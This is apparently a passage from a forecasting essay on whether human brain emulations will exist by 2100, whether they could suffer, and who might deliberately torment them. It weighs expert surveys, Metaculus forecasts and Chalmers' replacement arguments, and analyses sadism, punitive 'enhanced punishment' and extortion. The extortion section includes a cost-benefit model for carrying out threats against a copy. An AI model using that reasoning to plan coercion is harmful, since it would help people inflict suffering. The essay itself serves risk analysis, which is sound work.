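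The authors also have a stake in the answers. Kendziorra heads a company that offers cryopreservation, McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. A grant from CryoDAO, which funds cryonics research, paid for the study. This is a reason to look closely at how the authors worded the questions, though it doesn't make the data wrong, and they do report results that are awkward for their cause.

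One question concerned an animal brain preserved under ideal conditions, by chemical fixation followed by deep cooling. Respondents estimated the probability that someone could, in theory, use it to make an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if scientists had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded that particular animal's cells. The lower figure is the relevant one for people, because complete recordings of a living human brain are probably impossible.

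Respondents were split on an easier question, whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The engram researchers were less optimistic than the COSYNE group (30% versus 50%), though there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be chance. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, as their own estimates correlated at 0.76 with their guesses about everyone else's.

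Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of each species would exist. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent gave emulation a 10% chance by 2075 and a 50% chance by 2125. A straight line between those points gives 30% by 2100. The real figure could differ somewhat, because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years with none between 2095 and 2125. Someone who meant 2112, for example, had to answer 2125. Allowing for this rounding gives a range of about 24% to 40% by 2100.

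These answers seem inconsistent, because the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200 but gave only a 62% chance that an emulation could be made even in theory from a perfect structural map plus recordings. The theoretical question may have set a higher standard, since the emulation had to reproduce one individual's memories. Alternatively, many respondents may have read the question about dates as "if this is possible, when will it happen?" In that case, the 30% needs to be multiplied by the chance that emulation is possible, and using 62% for that chance gives about 19%. Some respondents wrote that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear, so both explanations are plausible.

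### What prediction sites show

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a human emulation about fifty years earlier than the neuroscientists do. On the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), the median of 173 forecasters was November 2073 as of 29 October 2025. In a copy from 16 October, the middle half of the distribution ran from January 2042 to 2207. Linear interpolation between the median and the upper quartile gives about a 55% chance of a full emulation by 2100.

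The lower quartile is hard to believe. It implies a one-in-four chance of a complete human emulation by early 2042, whereas Sandberg's optimistic model gave 2.4% by 2040 and the neuroscientists gave 10% by 2075. It also fits badly with the forecast for another, narrower Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, which opened in 2024. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The forecast was 1% on 16 November 2025, with 76 forecasters, and had risen to 4.5% by October 2026, with 85.

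That is a large relative increase, but the absolute chance is still small. It is also little direct evidence about 2100. In the October 2026 copy, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, so the five years would end in late 2035. Someone could consistently give uploading a 4.5% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2100. In the same copy, forecasters put the chance of uploading before AGI at 0.5%, which mostly reflects how soon they expect AGI.

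The play-money market *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* is the only source that directly gives a figure for 2100, which was 80% in August 2025. That is higher than all the other forecasts, even though the market's extra condition about philosophers should put it below a forecast of emulation alone. The market deserves very little weight, because few people have traded on it and nobody will collect their winnings for decades.

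### Why the dates differ

Part of the gap between 2064 and 2125 comes from different assumptions about whether the technology will ever arrive. Sandberg's median covers only futures in which it does. The Metaculus question is when it will arrive, and a forecaster who doubts that it ever will can put a lot of probability on very late dates, which may explain the upper quartile of 2207. The neuroscientists could answer "never", but their answers make more sense if some of them assumed that emulation is feasible.

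Forecasts also differ in what they count as an emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a copy whose behaviour could not be told apart from the original's. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* requires an emulated human who is functioning, lasting and sane. An emulation that had lost its sanity would fail that test but could still be deliberately made to suffer. "Mind uploading" usually means moving a particular person into a computer, which is a stricter requirement than making a mind that can suffer.

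The wording of a question can greatly change the forecasts people give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, discusses a survey that asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding events. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same event differently also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. There is no reason to think questions about emulation are less sensitive to wording.

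The respondents also differ in expertise. Neuroscientists know how hard it is to get one good recording from one animal, but most have no particular skill at forecasting. Metaculus users practise forecasting, but few are likely to have done laboratory work in neuroscience. Neither group has a track record on questions like this one, because nobody has yet emulated even a worm.

The two groups probably disagree most about AI. Sandberg's model has no term for AI speeding up research. None of the six sections of the neuroscientists' survey was about AI, so respondents may have imagined a century of science at roughly its present pace. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, use a site where the median forecast for general AI is only a few years away.

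### How much could AI speed things up?

Suppose the neuroscientists are right that emulation has an even chance by 2125 at the ordinary pace of research. From 2025, that is a century of work. Suppose AI starts to help in 2035, with 90 years of work left, and makes some of that work k times faster, while a share h stays at its old speed because it depends on living animals, chemistry and slow machines. The new date is

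2035 + 90 × (h + (1 − h)/k)

With a tenfold speed-up, the date is about 2060 if a fifth of the work stays slow, about 2085 if half does, and about 2109 if four fifths does. A hundredfold speed-up only moves the last date to 2107. These inputs are invented, but the results show that the disagreement is mainly about h, the share of the work that stays slow. If more than about 70% of the remaining work has to run at the speed of experiments, even extremely capable AI doesn't bring the date forward to 2100.

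There are good reasons to think that h is fairly small. Proofreading accounts for nearly all the cost of current wiring maps, and software can take over that kind of work. AI might also find the rules that relate structure to function, by fitting models to far more data from flies, fish and mice than people could analyse. It could design better microscopes and plan experiments so that fewer are needed.

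There would also be plenty of time, and probably money. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends place the arrival of general AI in the 2030s. If it arrives then, more than sixty years remain before the deadline. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, though only 35 people had answered. At that rate the economy would double in about ten years, and a $120 billion scan would soon be a much smaller expense than it is now.

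The opposing argument is that a computer can't work out what nobody has measured. The worm's connectome didn't show how strong its synapses were, and a more intelligent analysis of the same images might not have helped. Someone has to prepare the tissue, image it and record from living animals. Even the fast plan for a mouse takes five years, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Researchers can run only some of the experiments in parallel, because the plan is to learn the rules in small animals and test them in mice before applying them to people. The neuroscientists' median estimates put the mouse 20 years after the worm and the human 60 years after the mouse. Ethical limits on experiments with living people would also remain, however good AI became.

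The Metaculus figures give this argument some support. The median forecasts there are for a weak form of AGI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 28 months later, which would be around the start of 2030. Yet forecasters put the chance of mind uploading within five years of AGI at only 4.5%. Different people answered these questions, and they may have had different kinds of AGI in mind, but as a group they don't seem to expect superintelligence to produce emulations quickly.

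But a few years is a short time to build thousands of microscopes. The argument from experiments is convincing for the 2030s and perhaps the 2040s, and gets weaker after that. By 2080, AI-run laboratories could have been measuring brains for forty years, with instruments that don't exist yet, so it's hard to be confident that 70% of the work would still be slow.

AI could also make people less interested in emulation. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated workers who arrive before any other human-level AI. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave that order a 1% chance. If ordinary AI can do the work, few companies will pay to emulate human brains to get workers. The money would then have to come from people who want emulations for science, medicine or longer life. Those are strong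 motives, and the wish to live longer may be enough on its own. AI could also cause a war or a catastrophe that stops the research.

AI will probably bring forward the date of human emulation by more than a few years. That is a reason to estimate a higher probability than the neuroscientists' 30%, but not to treat emulation this century as nearly certain.

### A range for P(B)

The table converts each forecast into a chance by 2100.

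| Forecast | Chance by 2100 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 model, main version | 70% or slightly more | takes feasibility for granted; no budget for scanning |
| 2014 model, older price data | 37–49% | same |
| 2014 model, exponential trend | just under 25% | same; slow growth in computing |
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | 24–40% | low response rate; may take feasibility for granted |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | about 55% | implausibly high chance before 2042 |
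| Play-money market, August 2025 | 80% | very few traders; odd definition |

The neuroscientists' and Metaculus estimates deserve the most weight. The 2014 model is out of date, and its spread mostly reflects uncertainty about hardware, which now matters less. The neuroscientists' figure should go up to account for AI, and down because they may have taken feasibility for granted. It should also go up a little because this forecast counts a copy that has lost the original's memories, while their definition did not. The Metaculus figure should come down somewhat because part of it rests on very early arrival dates that almost no other evidence supports.

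A defensible range for P(B) by 2100 is 20% to 60%, with a central estimate of about 40%. An estimate below 20% would require a specific reason to think that emulation is impossible or that most of the remaining work can't be sped up. An estimate above 60% would require confidence that function can be inferred from structure well enough, that AI will remove most of the experimental delay, and that someone will still want to pay for the result.

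Based on the neuroscientists' answers, about two thirds of the chance of a human emulation by 2100 falls after 2075. AI would move some of that probability earlier, but in many of the futures where a human emulation is created by 2100, the first would still arrive only a decade or two before then.

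## Could an emulation suffer, and for how long?

A working copy of the woman in the opening case would beg the buyer to stop whether or not it felt anything, because it would say what she would have said. B can therefore be true while S is still in doubt. No instrument detects consciousness, as the philosopher Chalmers points out in *Mind Uploading* (2014), and even a complete physical description of a mouse doesn't seem to reveal whether the mouse is conscious or what its experience is like.

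### The functionalist argument

Functionalists think that an emulation could suffer. Their argument has four premises:

1. A brain has experiences, including suffering, because of some of its physical properties.
2. The properties that matter are its functional organisation, not its material.
3. A computer can have the same functional organisation as a brain.
4. A working emulation has that organisation in enough detail.

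If all four are true, an emulation suffers whenever it is in a state that corresponds to suffering in the original brain.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by how many parts it has, what states each part can be in, and how those states and the system's inputs determine what happens next. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the pain of a headache.) This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of an emulation, though a real emulation would only approximate that definition. Chalmers requires the organisation to be described in enough detail to determine everything the system can do, and thinks that copying the brain neuron by neuron would probably be enough.

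A computer couldn't have the same organisation as a brain if neurons did something that no computer can calculate. Chalmers sees little evidence that they do. If they did, an emulation that couldn't reproduce it probably wouldn't work, which would lower P(B), not P(S given B). Most of the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers defends that premise with a thought experiment. A man has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace his neurons one by one with silicon chips, each responding to every signal exactly as the original neuron did, until no neurons are left. His functional organisation never changes, so he behaves the same and complains about his head at every stage.

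If the all-silicon man feels nothing, his experience must have disappeared at some point as his neurons were replaced. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron ended a vivid headache, and nature doesn't seem to have laws with sudden jumps like that. If it faded, there was a halfway stage at which the man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, felt only a mild twinge but sincerely reported a throbbing headache. Joe was rational and alert, but wrong about everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the silicon man is conscious.

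That conclusion doesn't yet show that he suffers. He might be conscious but feel something neutral where the original man felt pain. Chalmers' "dancing qualia" argument addresses this possibility. He illustrates it with colours, but it works equally well with pain:

1. Suppose that a silicon brain feels something neutral in the state in which a human brain feels a headache.
2. Replace the human brain in ten equal steps. The feeling can't get from pain to neutral in ten steps that are all too small to notice, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference.
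3. Build the silicon circuit for that step, put it in the man's head beside the neurons it would replace, and add a switch between the two.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. The headache comes and goes, but the rest of his brain receives the same signals either way, so he never notices, even when he is paying full attention to it.

If a rational person would notice his headache vanishing and returning, then the supposition in the first step is false, and the silicon brain feels roughly what the human brain felt. Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

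The buyer's copy would be a program, though, rather than a brain made of chips. Chalmers extends the argument by imagining tiny people who each do the job of one neuron. They gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one of them does all the work. A processor running an emulation does much the same thing. If experience survives each of these changes, it survives the move into software.

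### Objections

The best-known objection is that a simulated storm isn't wet. On HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce makes this point about hurricanes and argues that there is no evidence that computer simulations of people would be conscious either. Chalmers replies that some properties carry over into a simulation, since a simulated computer is a computer. Whether a property carries over depends on whether it consists in organisation, as computing does and wetness doesn't. This answers the objection but doesn't establish that pain is more like computing than like wetness, which only the replacement argument supports.

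According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether a system is conscious depends crucially on its physical causal structure. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) describes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's version, in which an upload that reproduces the brain's information processing still isn't conscious if its hardware lacks the right causal structure. A defender of IIT could therefore accept that a brain made of chips wired like neurons is conscious, but deny that the same brain run as software on an ordinary computer is. A drawback of this view is that someone in agony could stop feeling anything when moved from the chips to the software, while still insisting that he was in agony. IIT wouldn't rule out S entirely, because someone might run an emulation on hardware built like a brain.

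Biological theorists hold that consciousness requires living tissue. Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) offers them a reply to the replacement argument. Water is liquid H₂O, so another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water. Perhaps a headache is likewise a particular pattern of activity across a *brain*, and the same pattern in silicon would not be a headache. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that a brain is producing it. At some stage there is no fact about whether the man still has his original headache, and he definitely has no other. So there is no Joe, who has a faint headache and mistakes it for a strong one, and no single neuron whose replacement ends the headache.

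This is a good reply, but it depends on two controversial assumptions: that consciousness has vague boundaries, and that each experience is a pattern across much of the brain, not something a small region can produce alone. It also means accepting that in some cases there is no fact about whether a man is in agony or feels nothing. Mogensen claims only that the replacement argument fails to show that silicon can be conscious. If he is right, functionalists have to fall back on a weaker point that Chalmers also makes, that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and no one has found a difference between them that would explain why only neurons can.

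Pearce proposes such a difference. Carbon has a unique chemistry, and he suggests that the unity of experience, in which sights, sounds and feelings belong to one mind, might require quantum coherence in the brain. On this view, an ordinary computer contains at most many tiny, separate experiences and never a subject who suffers. The proposal requires panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic feature of matter, and Pearce accepts that most scientists would reject it for that reason. He also says that none of his objections is decisive. If quantum effects change how neurons behave, a working emulation has to reproduce the results anyway. Pearce's idea threatens S only if coherence is essential to feeling and an ordinary computer can still reproduce all of coherence's effects on what the brain does.

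An emulation might behave correctly and feel nothing. Pearce notes that computers already beat people at chess without any sign of consciousness. But a chess program shares almost none of the brain's organisation, whereas an emulation copies the process that leads a person to say that something hurts. The philosopher John Searle imagines a patient who goes blind as silicon chips replace his brain, and who hears his own voice claim to see a red object. He wants to shout that he is blind, but he can't. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would need a physical basis, and there isn't one, because the chips and the remaining neurons are doing exactly what his neurons did when he could see.

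An emulation with no experience at all is harder to rule out than a case like Joe's, because it has no feelings to be wrong about. Mogensen reports that the philosopher Ned Block also questions the case of Joe. Block thinks that Joe's ability to examine his own experience is plainly malfunctioning, and that Chalmers begs the question by calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is normal. Mogensen expects that someone could repair this gap in the argument. Until then, the argument makes an unfeeling emulation look unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

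### What 67 experts think

The best available survey on this is Caviola and Saad's, run in February and March 2025. Its 67 participants were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people who worked on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found them through research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by writing to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare.

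People who think digital minds are plausible or important are more likely to be in those networks, and Caviola and Saad warn that they are probably overrepresented. Within the sample, the median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers but only 15% among the seven forecasters. Seven people are too few to prove much, and the question is partly about how fast technology will develop, but the gap suggests a different set of experts could have given quite different answers.

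The participants estimated how likely it is that various kinds of computer could, in principle, have experiences, and which kind would be the first digital mind.

| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |

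The median chance that there will never be a digital mind was 20%. The 15% for brain simulations mostly reflects timing and is not an estimate of how likely an emulation is to be conscious. Participants expected emulations to arrive late, if at all, while companies are already spending heavily to build machine-learning systems. In their comments, participants said an emulation, if anyone builds one, is more likely to have experiences than a machine-learning system.

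The 88% is closer to S, but it isn't a direct estimate of P(S given B), because it covers whether *some* brain simulation could have experiences, which might include a perfect one on ideal hardware. The buyer's copy would be one particular program running on whatever computers he could get. A participant who accepts IIT could give a high figure for simulations in general and still expect this copy to feel nothing.

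The survey question was also about experience, not suffering, and people can have the first without the second. Patients with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. An emulation might similarly experience sights and thoughts but no distress, especially if it left out chemistry that distress depends on. The phrase "in principle" is also ambiguous, as some participants complained about the survey's broader question on digital minds. It could mean only that something involves no contradiction, or that the laws of nature also allow it.

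The average answer for brain simulations was 81.3%, lower than the median, because some participants were much more doubtful than the rest. Functionalism is also less popular outside this sample. Caviola and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, though that was the largest group. But 36% would be too low an estimate of S, because a philosopher can reject some forms of functionalism and still expect an emulation to suffer. Chalmers, for example, holds that organisation determines experience but leaves open whether experience is something more than the physical process.

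### What "prolonged" means for software

Human captives and their captors age, fall ill and die, but an emulation is a program and doesn't age. It stops when the hardware fails, the electricity runs out or someone switches it off, and it may have no way to switch itself off.

Its running speed is adjustable too. If an emulation runs at k times normal speed,

clock time = subjective time ÷ k

An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would go through a century (about 36,525 days) in 36.5 days, or just over five weeks. At a million times normal speed, it would take 53 minutes.

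Running an emulation faster takes about the same number of operations, but the computer has to do them in less time. A thousandfold speed-up would need a thousand times the processing power that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for real time, or 26 to 344 exaFLOP/s. The chips would also have to exchange each simulated millisecond of signals in a millionth of a second. The human-scale model by Lu and colleagues ran far slower than real time and would have to run at least 65,000 times faster to reach that speed. The first emulations may well run at ordinary speed or slower, in which case a simulated century would take at least a century of real time.

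If functionalists are right, the copy would experience the five weeks as a hundred years, because it would pass through the same states in the same order and end up with a century of memories. Pearce disagrees, arguing on HedWeb that a computation lasting milliseconds can't feel the same as one lasting millennia. Caviola and Saad's participants raised the related possibility that harm depends on how long an experience lasts by the clock, not on how long it seems. On that view, the fast century is only as bad as five weeks of suffering. The central wording of this forecast uses subjective time, so it follows the functionalist view on this point.

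#### Copies and restored states

An owner can also run several copies at once. If the copies receive different inputs, they soon have different thoughts and are clearly separate victims. Whether exact duplicates running in step are separate victims is more controversial. Chalmers notes that a perfect twin would have the same kinds of experience as him but would still be someone else, since killing the twin would leave him alive. If that holds for software, two identical copies in pain are two victims. Someone who thinks an experience is just a pattern might reply that running the same pattern twice doesn't create a second experience. The answer doesn't affect the forecast, because a single victim is enough for it to come true.

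Restoring an emulation to an earlier state erases its memory of what happened since, but the suffering still happened. Suppose a hospital operates on a patient twice, each time giving her a drug that blocks memory but not pain. She remembers neither operation, but both hurt, and the second adds to the suffering even if it is identical to the first. Each run of a restored emulation likewise adds suffering, though dread and exhaustion don't carry over from one run to the next.

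#### Habituation and breakdown

A faithful copy of a mind would inherit its ways of coping as well as its capacity for pain. People get used to some lasting hardships and can become numb or detached under extreme strain. An emulation might do the same, so its suffering might not stay equally intense through a century of bad conditions. It might also break down so completely that no coherent subject remained to suffer, or it might break down and go on suffering, as some severely ill people do.

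Nobody knows how a human mind would hold up over many centuries, because nobody has lived that long. The evidence is better for a single lifetime, since some people live for decades with severe chronic pain or depression. Habituation is therefore a reason to expect less suffering than the running time suggests, but it does not rule out a lifetime of suffering.

An owner could restore the copy to an earlier state before it adapted, but this would produce only short episodes, which don't count as a lifetime here. He could also alter the program. However, the more he altered it, the less it would resemble a human brain, and the less the replacement argument would show about what it felt.

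### Could anyone detect it?

A proposal called Access, Monitor, Prevent (AMP) would use what scientists know about human brains to detect suffering in digital minds and stop it. It has three stages:

- **Access.** Developers may create an advanced digital system only if a series of small replacements could, in theory, turn a normally functioning human into it without changing the functional organisation. No step may replace more than a tenth of the system. By the dancing qualia argument, if such a system is conscious, its experiences are not very different from the human's.
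- **Monitor.** Developers watch the system for the signs that accompany suffering in people, including what it says, how it behaves and the patterns of activity that neuroscientists find in suffering brains.
- **Prevent.** They keep the system out of those states, for example by shielding it from whatever would cause them.

AMP favours emulations over other digital minds because an emulation shares the human design and people can interpret its states by comparing them with their own. This resemblance lets an emulation pass the access test, which a machine-learning system would almost certainly fail. It also means that an emulation can probably suffer like a human.

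The test covers only systems that could be reached from a human by replacing parts gradually. It doesn't assume that every system with the right organisation is conscious, so it could still be sound if functionalism were false in more exotic cases. An antimatter copy of a person, for instance, would have the same organisation, but no one could swap its parts with a normal person's one at a time, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact.

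The proposal has serious limits. It relies on the dancing qualia argument, which IIT contradicts and which Chalmers himself, by Mogensen's account, now considers weaker than the fading qualia argument. Developers can't check the access condition by building the series, because they would have to create minds they don't yet have permission to create. They would need a theoretical method, and none exists. Neuroscientists also have no complete list of the brain patterns that mark suffering. Removing an emulation's capacity for pain, which might seem the safest option, would make it fail the access condition, because it would no longer be organised like a normal human.

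AMP is also a rule for developers who want to avoid causing suffering. It could help an inspector recognise a victim, but it can't stop an owner who ignores it.

### Setting a probability

A forecaster can't settle this dispute by waiting for better experiments. If surgeons replaced part of someone's brain with chips, Chalmers predicts that the patient would report no change, and anyone else who agreed that the chips did the neurons' job would predict the same. Chalmers expects that most people would still be convinced once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. That would change opinion more than evidence, though it might affect how people treat emulations.

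What she can do is divide her confidence between the competing views, estimate the chance of S under each, and add up the results:

P(S given B) = sum over views of P(view given B) × P(S given that view and B)

For this estimate, views on consciousness can be sorted into three groups, and the percentages given for each are judgements. If the right organisation is sufficient on any hardware, an emulation would almost certainly be able to suffer, say 95%. The other 5% allows for an emulation that works but lacks the chemistry of distress. If the hardware must also have the right causal structure, as in integrated information theory (IIT), the chance that an emulation could suffer depends on whether someone runs one on brain-like hardware, say 20%. On the remaining views, experience requires living tissue or something else that no computer has, so the chance is zero.

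| Forecaster | Organisation is enough | Hardware structure matters | No computer can feel | P(S given B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 50% | 15% | 35% | about 51% |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | 20% | about 69% |
| Confident | 85% | 5% | 10% | about 82% |

The middle row is the most reasonable starting point. It is below the survey's average of 81% because the sample was favourable and the question was about any brain simulation in principle. It is still well above one half because the replacement argument has some force, even if Mogensen is right that it isn't conclusive, and its critics haven't identified what neurons have that a working emulation would lack. A defensible range for P(S given B) is 50% to 80%, with a central estimate of about 70%. Figures near 0% or 100% would require more confidence in one theory of consciousness than is justified.

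A 70% chance that emulations can suffer applies to emulations as a group and is not an estimate of the share that would suffer. Nearly all working human emulations could suffer if reproducing the brain's organisation is enough for feeling, and none could if no computer can feel. A world with a million emulations is therefore hardly more likely to contain one that can suffer than a world with ten.

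## Who would want to make an emulation suffer, and why?

The buyer in the opening case wants his copy to suffer. W, the third step of the forecast, is true if at least one person or system wants an emulation to suffer in a future where emulations exist and can suffer. The buyer counts towards W even if he never gets a copy, because getting one is part of R.

### Suffering that someone intends

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a side effect of an efficient way to get something else, as in factory farming. Agential s-risks arise when someone actively wants to cause harm. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agent.

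The event in this forecast belongs with the agential s-risks because of its cause, even though one tormented copy is nowhere near an astronomical amount of suffering. Baumann treats painful experiments and violent entertainment as incidental, but some of them count as deliberate in this forecast, such as a show whose audience wants the pain to be real.

The known motives for making an emulation suffer are cruelty for its own sake, punishment, coercion, revenge, and ideology. Baumann warns that future agents may have reasons for cruelty that nobody has thought of yet, and that a vivid example can seem more likely than it is.

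### Cruelty for its own sake

Some people enjoy hurting others, a trait psychologists call sadism. Along with Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism, and psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt), it makes up the "Dark Tetrad". *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes these traits as a continuum. Many people enjoy a political opponent's minor embarrassments, but only a few would enjoy watching torture.

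A few people certainly want to make others suffer. According to Althaus and Baumann, Mao took pleasure in watching torture, and Hitler ordered a film of the executions of the men who had tried to kill him in 1944, then watched it repeatedly. Private citizens can have the same wish. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school shooters, wrote at length about wanting to rape and torture people (Sotala and Gloor, 2017, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*).

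It's much harder to say how many such people there are. The revised Psychopathy Checklist, one of the most widely used measures of psychopathy, has 20 items in two groups. The first group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second. Researchers probably miss many of them, because most studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, and a cruel person with good self-control is less likely to end up in prison. Questionnaires given to the general public don't solve this, since a clever respondent can lie.

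*What is malevolence?*, an essay on defining and measuring malevolent traits, argues that worrying levels of these traits are common enough to affect the long-term future. But it defines malevolence as a tendency either to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. People who merely fail to value an emulation's well-being might neglect or overwork it, but they wouldn't spend resources to make it suffer.

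Even a reliable count of sadists wouldn't show how many would do this. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders as in a comparison group. That is a strong association, but a trait can be common among offenders even when very few people with the trait offend. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a population of 10 million:

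- 100,000 people are highly sadistic;
- 100 people would torture an emulation if they could;
- 50 of those 100 are highly sadistic.

A highly sadistic person is then about a hundred times as likely as anyone else to do it, but only one in 2,000 highly sadistic people would. The trait is therefore useful for comparing people but poorly predicts what any one of them will do.

Evidence about cruelty to people may not carry over to emulations, either. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2024) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, even if only for people who seem to deserve it. Spite is the wish to frustrate what someone else wants, whether or not it hurts them. A spiteful owner might be content to delete a copy that wanted to live, but a sadist would want it to suffer, and Buhler suggests that he may also want to see the suffering or be certain that it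 happened. Someone who thinks software can't feel therefore has less reason to torment an emulation. W depends on what people believe about emulations as well as on what is true of them, though a copy that begs like a person would probably convince many people that it can feel.

Running emulations faster than real time could make it easier to inflict prolonged suffering. To make a victim suffer for years, a kidnapper has to keep up his cruelty for years, and he may tire of it, feel pity or get caught. At the 10,000-fold speed that Story imagines, someone could start an emulation in a rage, go away for three days and come back to find that it had suffered for 82 years. The people who might cause such suffering would then include those whose cruelty is impulsive and soon passes.

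### Punishment

In 2013 an English court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka to at least thirty years in prison each for starving, abusing and murdering him. The Oxford philosopher Rebecca Roache thought this seemed almost laughably inadequate. In *Enhanced punishment*, she considered how technology might make the worst sentences more severe without inhumane methods. One idea was to upload a criminal's mind and run it a million times faster than normal, so that it would serve 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. She noted that this would cost taxpayers much less than keeping a prisoner alive that long, and that a few more hours would allow several subjective centuries of rehabilitation.

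Some readers thought Roache was recommending this. *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a reply on the same Oxford blog, Practical Ethics, described her as approving of such technology. In March 2014 Roache added a note that she doesn't advocate these punishments. A hostile article in The New Atlantis quotes her explanation that it is good to explore such ideas "before a politician does".

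Roache doubted that uploading would ever be a workable punishment. A court would need to know that the upload was the criminal and not a copy, and she thought philosophers might never settle that. This gives a careful court a good reason not to punish an upload, which might be an innocent copy. But the copy would remember committing the crime, and many people would probably consider it guilty.

One reader of her post made a stronger objection, which was that Britain could already use whips, racks and starvation diets, but doesn't because it considers it wrong for the state to inflict such suffering, whatever the criminal did. A state that accepts this principle shouldn't want the new punishment either, and any other state can already make prisoners suffer without new technology. Roache replied that there may be room for harsher sentences that still fall short of torture. She might be right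 about the politics, at least, because a sentence that a computer carries out in one working day, without anyone touching the prisoner, may look more humane than a whipping even if it is far worse for the prisoner.

A longer sentence isn't necessarily harsher. In a later reply to critics, quoted by Afflictor, Roache wrote that it might not be clear whether 300 years in prison is more severe than a present life sentence. So a long sentence alone would not mean that an emulation had been deliberately made to suffer.

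Many people say they want something much worse than a long sentence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. Between 11% and 14% of those in the US, the UK and Pakistan gave all of these answers:

- people should build a hell if there isn't one already, so that the wicked suffer terribly and without end;
- evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", chosen in a separate question about how long;
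- at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

Requiring all three makes it less likely that these people misread a question or answered carelessly. The percentages are still based on a fairly small number of people, probably a few dozen in each country, and endorsing hell in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Some may have been expressing a religious belief or their anger at evil people, without thinking about building anything.

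But W doesn't require all of them to mean it. The US has about 260 million adults, so 11% is about 29 million people. If only one in a thousand of them still wanted endless punishment once it became practical, that would be 29,000 people in the US alone. They would also think they were doing the right thing, so they might not feel the shame that restrains an ordinary sadist.

### Coercion

An extortionist could threaten to make a copy suffer unless someone who cares about it gives him what he wants. He doesn't have to enjoy the pain or think that the copy deserves it. The target might be a relative, or the original person if she is still alive. Sotala and Gloor suggest that someone might also create suffering to extort agents who care about reducing suffering in general. The extortionist could then use any copy, because the target wouldn't need a personal connection to it.

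If the target pays, the extortionist no longer needs to hurt the copy. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat costs him computing time and gets him nothing from that target. He has a selfish reason to do it only if he plans to threaten other people, who will take him more seriously if he kept his word. It pays him to carry out the threat if

n × d × V > C

where n is the number of future targets, d is how much his reputation raises the chance that each one pays, V is the ransom and C is the cost of running the emulation. With 20 future targets, a rise of five percentage points and a ransom of $1 million (all invented), he would spend up to $1 million. A subjective lifetime of 80 years is about 700,000 hours, so he could afford one only if the emulation cost less than about $1.40 an hour. The Metaculus forecasters' median for the first emulation was about $7,200 an hour. Coercion is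 therefore a weak motive for a lifetime of suffering until emulations become very cheap, although a shorter ordeal might pay much sooner.

An extortionist might also fake the suffering. Since no instrument detects consciousness, he could show the family an unconscious program that screams convincingly. But relatives could ask it about things only the real person would remember, and an extortionist who already has a working emulation may find it easier to use it than to make a fake.

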